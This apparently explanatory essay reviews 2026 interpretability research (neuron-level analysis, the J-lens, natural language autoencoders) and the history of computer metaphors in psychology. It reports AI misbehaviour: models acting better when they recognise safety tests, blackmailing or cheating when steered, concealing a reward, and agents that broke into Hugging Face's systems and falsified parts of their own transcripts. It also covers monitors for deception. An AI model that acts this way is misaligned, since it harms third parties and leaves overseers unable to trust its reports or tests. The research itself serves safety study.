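Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by responding to one thing, then adds related things, then things related to those. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

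A neuron could plausibly develop this way, but the same kind of explanation could fit almost any set of examples, because four or five steps can connect nearly anything to nearly anything else. Leiphone describes a neuron that began with yellow canola flowers, spread to yellow things, round things and dogs in fields of flowers, and ended up at broccoli. When Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to look for patterns in BERT, participants found them in random directions about as often as in neurons.

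If "diy" was the link, copies of the network saved during training should show the neuron responding to "diy" before "do it yourself". Cammarata says he has watched neurons develop in this way, and that the idea has held up wherever he has looked. This is much stronger evidence than a chain thought up afterwards, though writing down the expected order before looking would make it stronger still.

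### Can a description predict what a neuron does?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, appeared on November 10. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

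This lets researchers ignore most weak activations, which helps a great deal in practice, but it is poor evidence against packing. If a neuron stood for three unrelated concepts, each appearing in one token out of a thousand, it would still be inactive for at least 99.7% of tokens. The theory of superposition predicts that packed features will be rare.

Another part of the study is more directly relevant to packing. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later ones use its output, then used this to sort the neuron's activations into groups, or modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron was mainly about Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

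They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test of the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% correct |
| Remove the neuron, then replace its strong activations with guesses based on the description | Repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this way |
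| Write new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of existing text |

A vague description such as "the American West" would be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from random text, so the 95% is less impressive than it looks. Distinguishing passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be a harder test. The 73% is more informative, because the guesses had to be good enough for the rest of the model to use. The new text partly answers the BERT illusion, because an agent that writes its own sentences isn't limited to one existing collection. But the agent could still succeed with a description that covers only one of a neuron's functions.

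### What a neuron adds to the output

Researchers studying preferred stimuli, from Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats onwards, have all looked for what makes a neuron active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, instead studied what a neuron adds once it is active. Each neuron in a transformer has a fixed vector. Whenever the neuron is active, the model multiplies this vector by the activation and adds the result to the vector that passes from layer to layer. They used a tool called the J-lens to interpret what each neuron adds.

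One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model's output toward "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged only by these inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic. An automated description of when the neuron is active, of the kind common in earlier research, doesn't mention the name.

In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a problem for the idea of packing, because a neuron whose fixed vector contained both "John" and "glacier" would add both whenever it was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. The result depends on the J-lens, which could miss a concept that has no convenient name.

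Shone and Dunlap took up two other common objections to neurons. Some researchers thought that the meaning of a direction changed from layer to layer, but when Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Others had pointed out that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but they found that most of these neurons stand for something related to the fact, so a person could still read the fact from them.

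Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also performed worse than simple trained classifiers, but neurons have the advantage of being usable without training anything first. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

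### How far does the new picture reach?

The return to neurons began before Goodfire's work. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at the lab Transluce, showed that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE entries. It also introduced a method for tracing circuits through neurons, a task for which SAEs had seemed necessary in language models. But a manageable list of the neurons behind one next word is still far from explaining complex behaviour, such as a plan that an agent follows over thousands of words.

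The lists may also grow too long to manage as models get larger. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 28, 2026) applied Tigges and colleagues' limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

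inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% figure leaves out a shared expert that is active for every token. With it included, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the model had already sorted the tokens among the experts. None of this shows that individual neurons have several meanings, since a big model could simply use a lot of clean ones. inneratom-ai has promised a separate study that will test the 90% claim by labelling neurons.

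The choice of text could matter even more. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that safety researchers mostly want to understand models in unfamiliar situations, and asks how well the descriptions would work on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A description should also tell people more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would. Ordinary text is probably the easiest case, and the BERT illusion is a good reason to take this objection seriously.

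Superposition could also occur in other parts of a model but not among its neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the vector that passes from layer to layer, where there is more need to save space, but thinks it would create too much interference among neurons. If she is right, an SAE trained on those vectors might still be useful, even though the neurons would not need untangling.

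Image classifiers also provide some evidence for the older view. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes SAEs that split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into purer features. But SAEs can also find readable features in networks with random weights, so this doesn't settle whether the neurons were mixtures. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with the directions along which its activations vary most. The explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is an old design, but that would limit his claim to modern networks.

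Other researchers had mixed reactions to the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a big change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

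Goodfire also has money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Goodfire had an interest in the earlier view too. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, had discussed breakthroughs in "resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders" in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. The results from Transluce and from the Anthropic fellows are valuable partly because neither group works for Goodfire.

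### An experiment that could separate the two accounts

The two accounts differ on why concepts share a neuron. If networks pack concepts, unrelated ones can share a neuron as long as they seldom occur together. If neurons grow by generalization, the concepts that share one should be related, either directly or through a chain of related concepts.

The best-known experiments on each side don't show which account is right. The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition had to store features that didn't resemble each other, so there was nothing to generalize from. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Leiphone reports that all ten neurons were readable and had only become broader. One of them covered curves at every angle, which had previously taken ten detectors. But curves are common and resemble each other,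 whereas superposition should help mainly with rare features, so this was an easy test of Cammarata's account.

A fairer test would control both how similar two concepts are and how often they occur together in the training data. For example, researchers might write texts in which violins and cellos appear together, violins and glaciers never do, and all three are rare. They would then train networks with too few neurons to give each concept its own. Either generalization or packing could explain violins and cellos sharing a neuron, but generalization would not easily explain violins regularly sharing one with glaciers. Packing should also give violins different partners in networks trained from different random starting weights, since many arrangements would work about equally well.

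The researchers could then look for later neurons that separate violins from glaciers, and search saved copies of the network for intermediate steps connecting the two. The people or models judging whether two things are related should also see pairs taken from different neurons, without knowing which pairs are which. If they find links just as often in the pairs from different neurons, a link between canola and broccoli is no evidence of how a neuron developed.

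## Why do researchers now speak of a model's thoughts?

An investigator asking why an AI agent broke into another company's computers wants an answer such as "it thought this was a test". Even a perfect list of the neurons behind each word of the agent's output would not provide one. In 2025 and 2026, two leading interpretability teams decided to aim for answers of that kind, and words from psychology became common in the field's papers.

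### Two teams change their goal

Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues write that near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach, and that the field's successes had come from very incomplete knowledge of models. They had also found it easy to fool themselves, having spent much of 2024 improving SAE scores without learning what better scores were useful for. They now want each project to have a proxy task, a test that would convince them they had come closer to making AI safe if they passed it.

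*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's safety tests, but only because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. This made the tests informative again, although most of the model remained unexplained. Nanda adds that this simple edit worked better than more complex methods.

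Nanda had been moving in this direction for some time. The introduction to a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin describes a modest hope of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, and filling the gaps with other safety methods. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be for. The team had conceded that ambitious reverse engineering might still succeed with more time, and did not ask others to stop pursuing it.

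A year later, Lindsey (2026) explained the Anthropic team's own shift in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Full understanding proved difficult, while turning internal activity into text was going better. Newer models had also made the shift more urgent. People who monitor a model mostly read what it writes, including any reasoning before its answer, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down. Models had also attacked real computer systems, and Lindsey says that investigations of such cases often depend on what the model was "thinking", a word he puts in quotation marks.

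*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the evidence available to investigators after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Two outside groups spent six days on site, relying mainly on about 1,300 transcripts written by the agents themselves. One of the groups, METR, found that the agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Nobody could run the main model again to question it.

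The mental vocabulary came partly from researchers, who wanted to know what a model knew, expected or intended before they had tools to find out. This makes it tempting to interpret any tool's output as evidence of those mental states.

### A loop called UNDERSTAND

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, complained in 1976 that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", and then half believed that the parts did what the names described. He called these names wishful mnemonics. He advised programmers to call the main loop "G0034" instead, and to see whether anyone could still be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding. He thought the General Problem Solver, a famous program from the 1950s, would have caused less excitement if it had been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

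Interpretability researchers are in a better position than McDermott's programmers, who named a part before it did anything. They find something in a trained network and test it before they name it. But McDermott's remedy of using a meaningless label still works, because it lets us see how much the everyday word adds to a result.

In the "rabbit" couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" before it began the line. If the feature is given a neutral label, G0034, the finding is that G0034 is active at the line break, corresponds to a word several tokens away, and affects the line when researchers alter it. This covers a good part of what people mean by a plan. "Planning" also suggests weighing alternatives, dropping a plan that goes badly, and pursuing an aim over days. The experiments show that candidate rhymes can be active early, but they don't establish any of these abilities. Even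 in verse, Lindsey and colleagues found planned words only about half the time.

### Fear, calm and desperation

In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which characters felt each of 171 emotions, ran the stories back through it, and used the activations to find a direction for each emotion. The directions responded to more than emotional words. When a user claimed to have taken increasing doses of the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active.

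The researchers also changed the activations. Adding the "desperate" direction made the model more likely to blackmail somebody in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve properly. Adding the "calm" direction had the opposite effect. Even if the first direction is given a neutral label, the finding is still that a direction taken from stories about desperate people makes the model act more like them. This is useful to know about a system that works unsupervised, and few people would have looked for it without the word "desperate".

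A person's emotions usually last a while and are their own. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions they studied in Claude mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at hand, so when Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions. The researchers speak of "functional emotions" and say that their results don't show whether the model feels anything.

A careless reader might make the mistake here that neuroscientists call reverse inference, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists among the problems of brain imaging. Researchers saw activity in a brain region and concluded that the person was in a particular mental state, although most regions take part in many. Similarly, an active "desperate" direction could mean that the model is about to cheat, or that a user has mentioned a desperate friend. The steering experiment shows what the direction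 can cause, but not what is happening each time it is active.

### The words a model is ready to say

In the 1980s, Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory to explain which information in the brain becomes conscious. The brain has many specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, which work fast and mostly in isolation. Information becomes conscious, meaning that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared workspace that the other processors can read. The workspace holds little at a time, so contents compete to enter. Baars took the idea partly from AI programs of the 1970s in which separate modules wrote on a common "blackboard", so the metaphor has now returned to AI.

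Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic apply it to Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, the one Shone and Dunlap later used on neurons. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activations at one layer and position would change the vectors in the model's final layer, at that position and later ones. They average the answers over many positions in a thousand texts. This gives one grid of numbers, J, for each layer. To read an activation vector h, they compute

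word scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here "norm" rescales the vector, and W is the model's own last step, which turns a vector into a score for every token. The readout is the few tokens with the highest scores.

The averaging matters most. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 in three texts. The average is 0.4, so "spider" will appear in the readout when that direction is active. A push that raises the score by 1.2 in one text and lowers it by 0.6 in each of the other two has an average effect of zero, so the word won't appear. A readout therefore lists words that the activations would tend to make the model say across many contexts, whether or not it says them in this one.

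The researchers chose these directions because they lead to words, so it is expected that the model can report them. If the experiments are right, the same directions also have other properties that conscious information has according to the theory.

| What the theory says of the brain | What Gurnee and colleagues found in the model |
|---|---|
| People can call something to mind on purpose | Told to count to five and introspect, the model has "thoughts" and "consciousness" in its readout while it writes numbers |
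| Deliberate reasoning needs the workspace | With these directions suppressed, the model still writes fluently but struggles with complex reasoning |
| Many processes can read the contents | These directions connect with the model's weights more broadly than others do |
| The workspace holds little at a time | Most of the model's features lie outside it |
| Contents compete, and the winner takes over suddenly | Some competition, but it is unclear whether anything resembles the sudden takeover |
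| Separate processors send signals round in loops | No clear equivalent, since signals pass through the layers once |

Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, describes an intervention that stopped a model from reporting that a text was in Spanish or reasoning with that fact. The model still handled the language automatically. The fact seemed to have two routes through the model, and the intervention blocked only one.

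The model therefore does better on the tests of function than on the tests of structure. Gurnee and colleagues agree, and take no position on whether the model experiences anything. They also point out that a shared format would be useful to any system that has to store an intermediate result once and use it in many ways. This is a reason to expect some kind of workspace in a capable model, and to be careful about treating one as a sign of consciousness.

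Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, are more enthusiastic. They are the best-known proponents of the theory's neuronal version, and call the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it gives the theory a testable, mechanistic form. They exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey while the Anthropic report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so their expert opinion is not quite an outside one.

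The lens also has technical limits. It can only identify concepts that fit in one token, and its readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. In October 2026 Anthropic published an improved version by Kola Ayonrinde and Lindsey, who found that some positions in the text contribute very noisy numbers to the average. Their version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate grid to each, and in effect discards the bad clusters. It shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, which means the original lens missed some.

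### Training a translator without a bilingual

While the J-lens gives single words, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) get whole paragraphs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts as two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in its prompt in place of a word and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, takes only that description as input and produces an estimate of the original vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the NLA to an SAE in which English replaces the learned dictionary, so nobody has to label the entries afterwards.

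Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never been given a middle-layer vector in place of a word. The researchers first have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text. They train the verbalizer to write each summary from the vector at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor to produce that vector from the summary. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer writes descriptions of a vector, the reconstructor rebuilds the vector from each one, and training makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions, and a penalty limits the verbalizer's drift into gibberish.

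They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the vectors from their mean)

If the vectors lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. An NLA scores about 0.3 or 0.4 with the summaries alone, and further training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

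Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this procedure rewards a description for being true, or even readable. The descriptions are readable because training started from readable summaries, and they keep the style of those summaries, including the bold headings. Those summaries described the preceding text, so the verbalizer first learns to describe a passage, and researchers then hope that it will also describe how the model interprets the passage.

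### What would show a translation to be wrong?

Researchers can't check a description of a model's activations by asking a second interpreter, as a court could, because nobody understands activations the way an interpreter understands a language. They have to test predictions that would fail if the description were wrong.

Claims about the text are the easiest to check, and many of them are false. For the couplet about the rabbit, the NLA's description included an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description included a source the passage doesn't mention. False claims remained common throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims were more often right when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim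 usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to check a single claim. The researchers therefore read NLA descriptions for repeated themes. But anyone can read the text without an NLA. People want the tool for claims about what the model believes, and accuracy about the text doesn't guarantee accuracy about those beliefs.

A good reconstruction is also weak evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of the natural language autoencoder (NLA) that receives vectors from 12 consecutive positions. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens scored 0.64, while this NLA scored about 0.8. Quoting the text without describing the model would therefore be enough to get most of that score.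 Based on their other tests, the researchers doubt that this is much of a problem at present. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also looked for a hidden code in the standard version's descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling them and translating them into French, and the scores fell only slightly.

Interventions give more direct evidence about the model. The researchers edited the description of the couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese", then turned both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. About half the time, the line then ended in a word that fitted the edit. This might only show that a vector made from the word "mouse" makes a model produce that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded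 even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activations, odd answers became more common. A random vector had less effect. The edit seemed to change the model's answer by changing how it interpreted the situation.

The most convincing check tested the NLA's output against something outside the model, the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's output repeatedly referred to Russian well before the switch, and before any plausible cue in the text, as if the user's "real" language were in question. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data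 and found such examples.

In another case, mental terms could easily have misled the researchers. The model had worked out that a sum was 491, a rigged tool returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model was registering a discrepancy, not planning to deceive. An attribution graph supported the explanation that the model relied more on its own earlier calculation than on the tool.

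The hardest claims to check are about whether a model secretly suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the model as suspicious if the description of any one of them mentioned an evaluation. This rule can raise many false alarms: if each description had a 1% chance of wrongly mentioning an evaluation, about 40% of responses would be flagged by chance. The researchers therefore compared rates across settings, and found more apparent suspicion in tests than in ordinary use, and less when they made the tests more realistic. But the verbalizer that writes the descriptions is a language model too, and it may recognise a test-like passage from the activations and call it a test, whatever the original model made of it. The researchers also added and removed a direction for suspicion without changing the text, and the descriptions changed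 as expected. Differences in the text can't explain that result, but it still assumes that the direction represents suspicion.

Researchers could avoid the text by describing vectors that no text produced. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does something like this by combining vectors in word analogies, where the right answer is known, and reports that the descriptions follow the structure of the analogies. Word analogies are very different from hidden suspicions, but researchers could at least tell when a description was wrong.

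### Are the mental words worth having?

The best argument for words like "thoughts" is that they suggest predictions that a neutral label for a set of directions, such as "G0034", would not. If a model's silent reasoning uses the same representations as its speech, then changing what it would say if asked should also change what it does when it isn't asked. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and told it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the original situations without being interrupted, even though it had not been trained directly on that behaviour. Words such as "honest" had appeared in its J-lens readouts, and removing those representations undid most of the improvement.

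A monitor can also be useful when its label is only roughly right. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 responses are deceptive, and a "deception" signal appears in 90% of those and 5% of the others. It will flag 90 deceptive responses and 495 innocent ones. Only 15% of the flags are correct, so a flag can't be taken to mean that the model lied. But an investigator now has 585 responses to read instead of 10,000, and misses only ten of the deceptive ones. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. AI agents with NLAs were also better than agents without them at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

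*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that NLAs fail as explanations, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a statement, and as monitors, because the verbalizer can invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. The claim about monitors is too strong, given the results with monitoring and auditing. The claim about explanations is harder to answer. An attribution graph at least shows a route that someone can try to block, whereas an NLA produces a paragraph with no account of where each sentence came from.

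Public descriptions tend to omit these qualifications. The technical paper calls NLA output "plausible interpretations", but Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Lin and Chanin (2026), in a Neuronpedia post also titled *Natural Language Autoencoders*, say that the tools "directly translate" activations. Translation requires an original with its own meaning, and the experiments are partly meant to find out whether activations have a meaning that English can express. Similarly, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces its subject with the example of an image popping into the reader's head. People experience such images, but the paper is about information that a model can report and use.

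In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined, without writing anything about a test. The NLA's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A second network wrote those words, including "feels" and "me", though they read naturally as Claude talking to itself. Training had rewarded that network only for helping a third network rebuild a list of numbers.

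## What happened when psychology took the computer as its picture of the mind?

Psychologists described human thought in terms of computers long before interpretability researchers described networks in words like "thoughts". Over about seventy years, that comparison has led to both discoveries and mistakes.

Gigerenzer (1991), in *From Tools to Theories*, treats such comparisons as part of a wider pattern in which scientists turn their tools into theories. A tool they use every day suggests a new way to picture what they study, and colleagues who use the same tool accept the picture easily. For example, after astronomers came to depend on mechanical clocks, people began to see the universe as clockwork.

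### How a statistical method became a theory of hearing

Psychologists used to think that a person hears a faint tone if its effect on the nervous system passes a fixed threshold. Around 1955 W. P. Tanner and others proposed that the brain works more like a statistician choosing between two hypotheses, "only noise" and "noise plus a tone". The evidence varies from moment to moment even in silence, and a tone shifts it upwards. The listener says yes when the evidence passes a cut-off, and chooses the cut-off by weighing the consequences of missing a tone against those of a false alarm.

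Suppose Ann says yes on 84 of 100 trials with a tone and 50 of 100 without one, while Ben says yes on 50 of 100 with a tone and 16 of 100 without. If we count only the tones they caught, Ann seems to have better hearing. In the new theory they hear equally well, because the tone shifts the evidence by the same amount for both, and Ann has a lower cut-off for saying yes. As far as Gigerenzer can tell, psychologists had not commonly collected both kinds of error before, so the metaphor changed what they measured as well as how they talked.

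It could also narrow what psychologists measured. Albert Michotte had studied when people watching moving dots thought one seemed to push another, and Jean Piaget had distinguished 17 kinds of causality in children's thinking. In 1967 Harold Kelley proposed that people find causes by unconsciously performing an analysis of variance, a statistical method used by then in about 70% of experimental psychology articles. Because the method needs frequencies, his followers told people how often events occurred, and they concentrated on the one kind of cause it can detect.

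The history before 1955 supports Gigerenzer's view. In 1927 Louis Thurstone published a model with the same mathematics as Tanner's, but never took the small step of adding a cut-off and penalties for errors. In the 1940s Egon Brunswik called the perceiving mind an "intuitive statistician", but most of his colleagues rejected the idea. His statistician calculated correlations, which experimenters associated with a rival school of psychology. By 1955 more than 80% of experimental articles in leading journals used statistical tests, and theories of the mind as a statistician soon became popular. But these are only two cases, and Tanner's group worked alongside engineers who used the same mathematics to detect radar signals. The tool may have come from the engineers rather than from psychologists' own data analysis.

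In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote programs that proved theorems by manipulating symbols, and proposed that people think the same way. Other psychologists were reluctant to accept this. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that these psychologists came round only after they had become used to processing their own data on personal computers. Familiarity probably helped, but memory researchers were using the language of computing by the 1960s, when few of them had their own computer, so owning one can't have been essential.

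### Memory as a storehouse

People compared memory to storage long before there were computers. The encyclopedia entry *Memory* mentions Aristotle's comparison with impressions in wax and treats the computer metaphor as a version of the storehouse. In 1980 the psychologist Henry Roediger catalogued the metaphors scholars had used for memory, including an aviary, a library, a tape recorder and a garbage can. Most picture memories as objects in a space and remembering as a search through it. In *Implicit and explicit memory models*, Roediger adds that almost all scientific theories of memory make the same assumptions as everyday speech.

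The computer added detail to this picture, because engineers divide a machine's memory into parts and know how long each operation takes. In the late 1950s, researchers began to describe perception in stages of information processing (Malmberg, 2019). *Storage and Retrieval Processes in Long-Term Memory* (Shiffrin and Atkinson, 1969) proposes three memory stores. The sensory register briefly holds what the senses take in, the short-term store holds what a person is keeping in mind, and the long-term store is permanent. In this theory, people forget things in the long-term store because they fail to find them, and the search becomes less efficient as new information arrives.

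In 1966 Saul Sternberg timed how people search short-term memory. He asked them to memorise up to six digits, showed them a digit, and measured how long they took to say whether it was on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds, whether the answer was yes or no. If people checked the digits one by one and stopped at a match, they would get through only about half the list on average when the answer was yes, so an extra digit would add half as much time to a yes as to a no. Sternberg concluded that people check the entire list even after finding a match.

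That seems an odd way for a person to search, but it makes sense for a fast machine if stopping to decide after each item takes longer than finishing the list. The computer metaphor had led to a precise experiment and a surprising result. But the result did not establish that the metaphor was right, because James Townsend and others later showed that people could produce the same response times by checking all the digits at once, if they checked more slowly when the list was longer.

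The storehouse metaphor gives no reason to expect memories to change when people recall them. Yet Frederic Bartlett had published experiments in 1932 in which English participants made a Native American story more familiar each time they retold it, for instance by turning canoes into boats. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Memory metaphors*, contrast the storehouse with a view of memory as correspondence to past events. The first view encourages researchers to measure how much a person recalls, and the second how much of the person's account is true. A witness who recalls eight out of ten events and invents eight more would score 80% on the first measure but 50% on the second.

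### Did you see any broken glass?

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, they asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, sometimes replacing "hit" with another verb. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour with "smashed", 39.3 with "collided", 38.1 with "bumped", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted". The cars' real speed had less influence. The average estimate was 37.7 for a staged crash at 20 miles per hour, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two at 40.

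The verb might have swayed only people who were hesitating between two numbers, so Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment in which they showed 150 students one film. They asked 50 students about the speed using "smashed" and 50 using "hit", and did not ask the rest about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, the students answered ten more questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of those who hadn't been asked about speed. Even among students who had given similar speed estimates, those who heard "smashed" were on average about 12 percentage points more likely to report glass.

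Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people saw and what they learned from the question had merged into one memory. The results fit this account but don't require it. Students who remembered little of the film might have reasoned that a smash must have broken some glass. A defender of the storehouse metaphor could also say that the students stored the information from the question separately and later retrieved it instead of their memory of the film.

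In 2000, Karim Nader and colleagues found better evidence that remembering can alter a memory. They trained rats to fear a tone. When they played the tone again and then injected a drug that stops brain cells from making proteins, the rats later showed much less fear. The drug had no such effect on rats that had not heard the tone again. Recalling the memory seemed to make it unstable until the brain had stored it again.

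Psychologists could have got this idea from computers. In most computers of the 1960s, reading data from the main memory erased it, and the machine had to write it back at once. Programmers didn't need to know this, and psychologists seem to have borrowed the programmer's view, in which reading changes nothing. People who pictured electricity as water without understanding how water tanks work had the same trouble.

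### Who reads the neural code?

Neuroscientists make a related comparison when they say that a neuron "encodes" something. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, argues that this confuses the experimenter's point of view with the animal's. An experimenter who shows a cat bars at different angles and records a cell's firing can learn to infer the angle from the firing. The cat's brain has only the firing, so it can't learn the code by comparing the firing with the angle. Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, a response to commentaries on that article, discusses the cells that make the heart beat. They fire faster when a person runs faster, so an experimenter could estimate running speed from their firing, but few people would say that the heart encodes it.

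He also describes a case where he thinks the metaphor misled researchers. Animals locate high-pitched sounds partly by comparing their loudness at each ear. For decades, researchers believed that certain brainstem cells encoded this difference in their firing rate. In 2018 Franken and colleagues found that experimenters had been recording the wrong cells. The cells that signal to other areas fire only briefly, so people looking for a steady rate had missed them. Searching for a code could easily cause this mistake, although cells that fire briefly would be easy to miss anyway.

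In one of the replies, Justin Garson argued that without the metaphor, Edgar Adrian could hardly have asked the questions that led him to discover, in the early twentieth century, that nerves fire faster when a stimulus is stronger. Brette answered that scientists study how air pressure relates to rain without supposing that one encodes the other. He is right that such questions can be asked without the metaphor, but this doesn't show that Adrian would have asked them.

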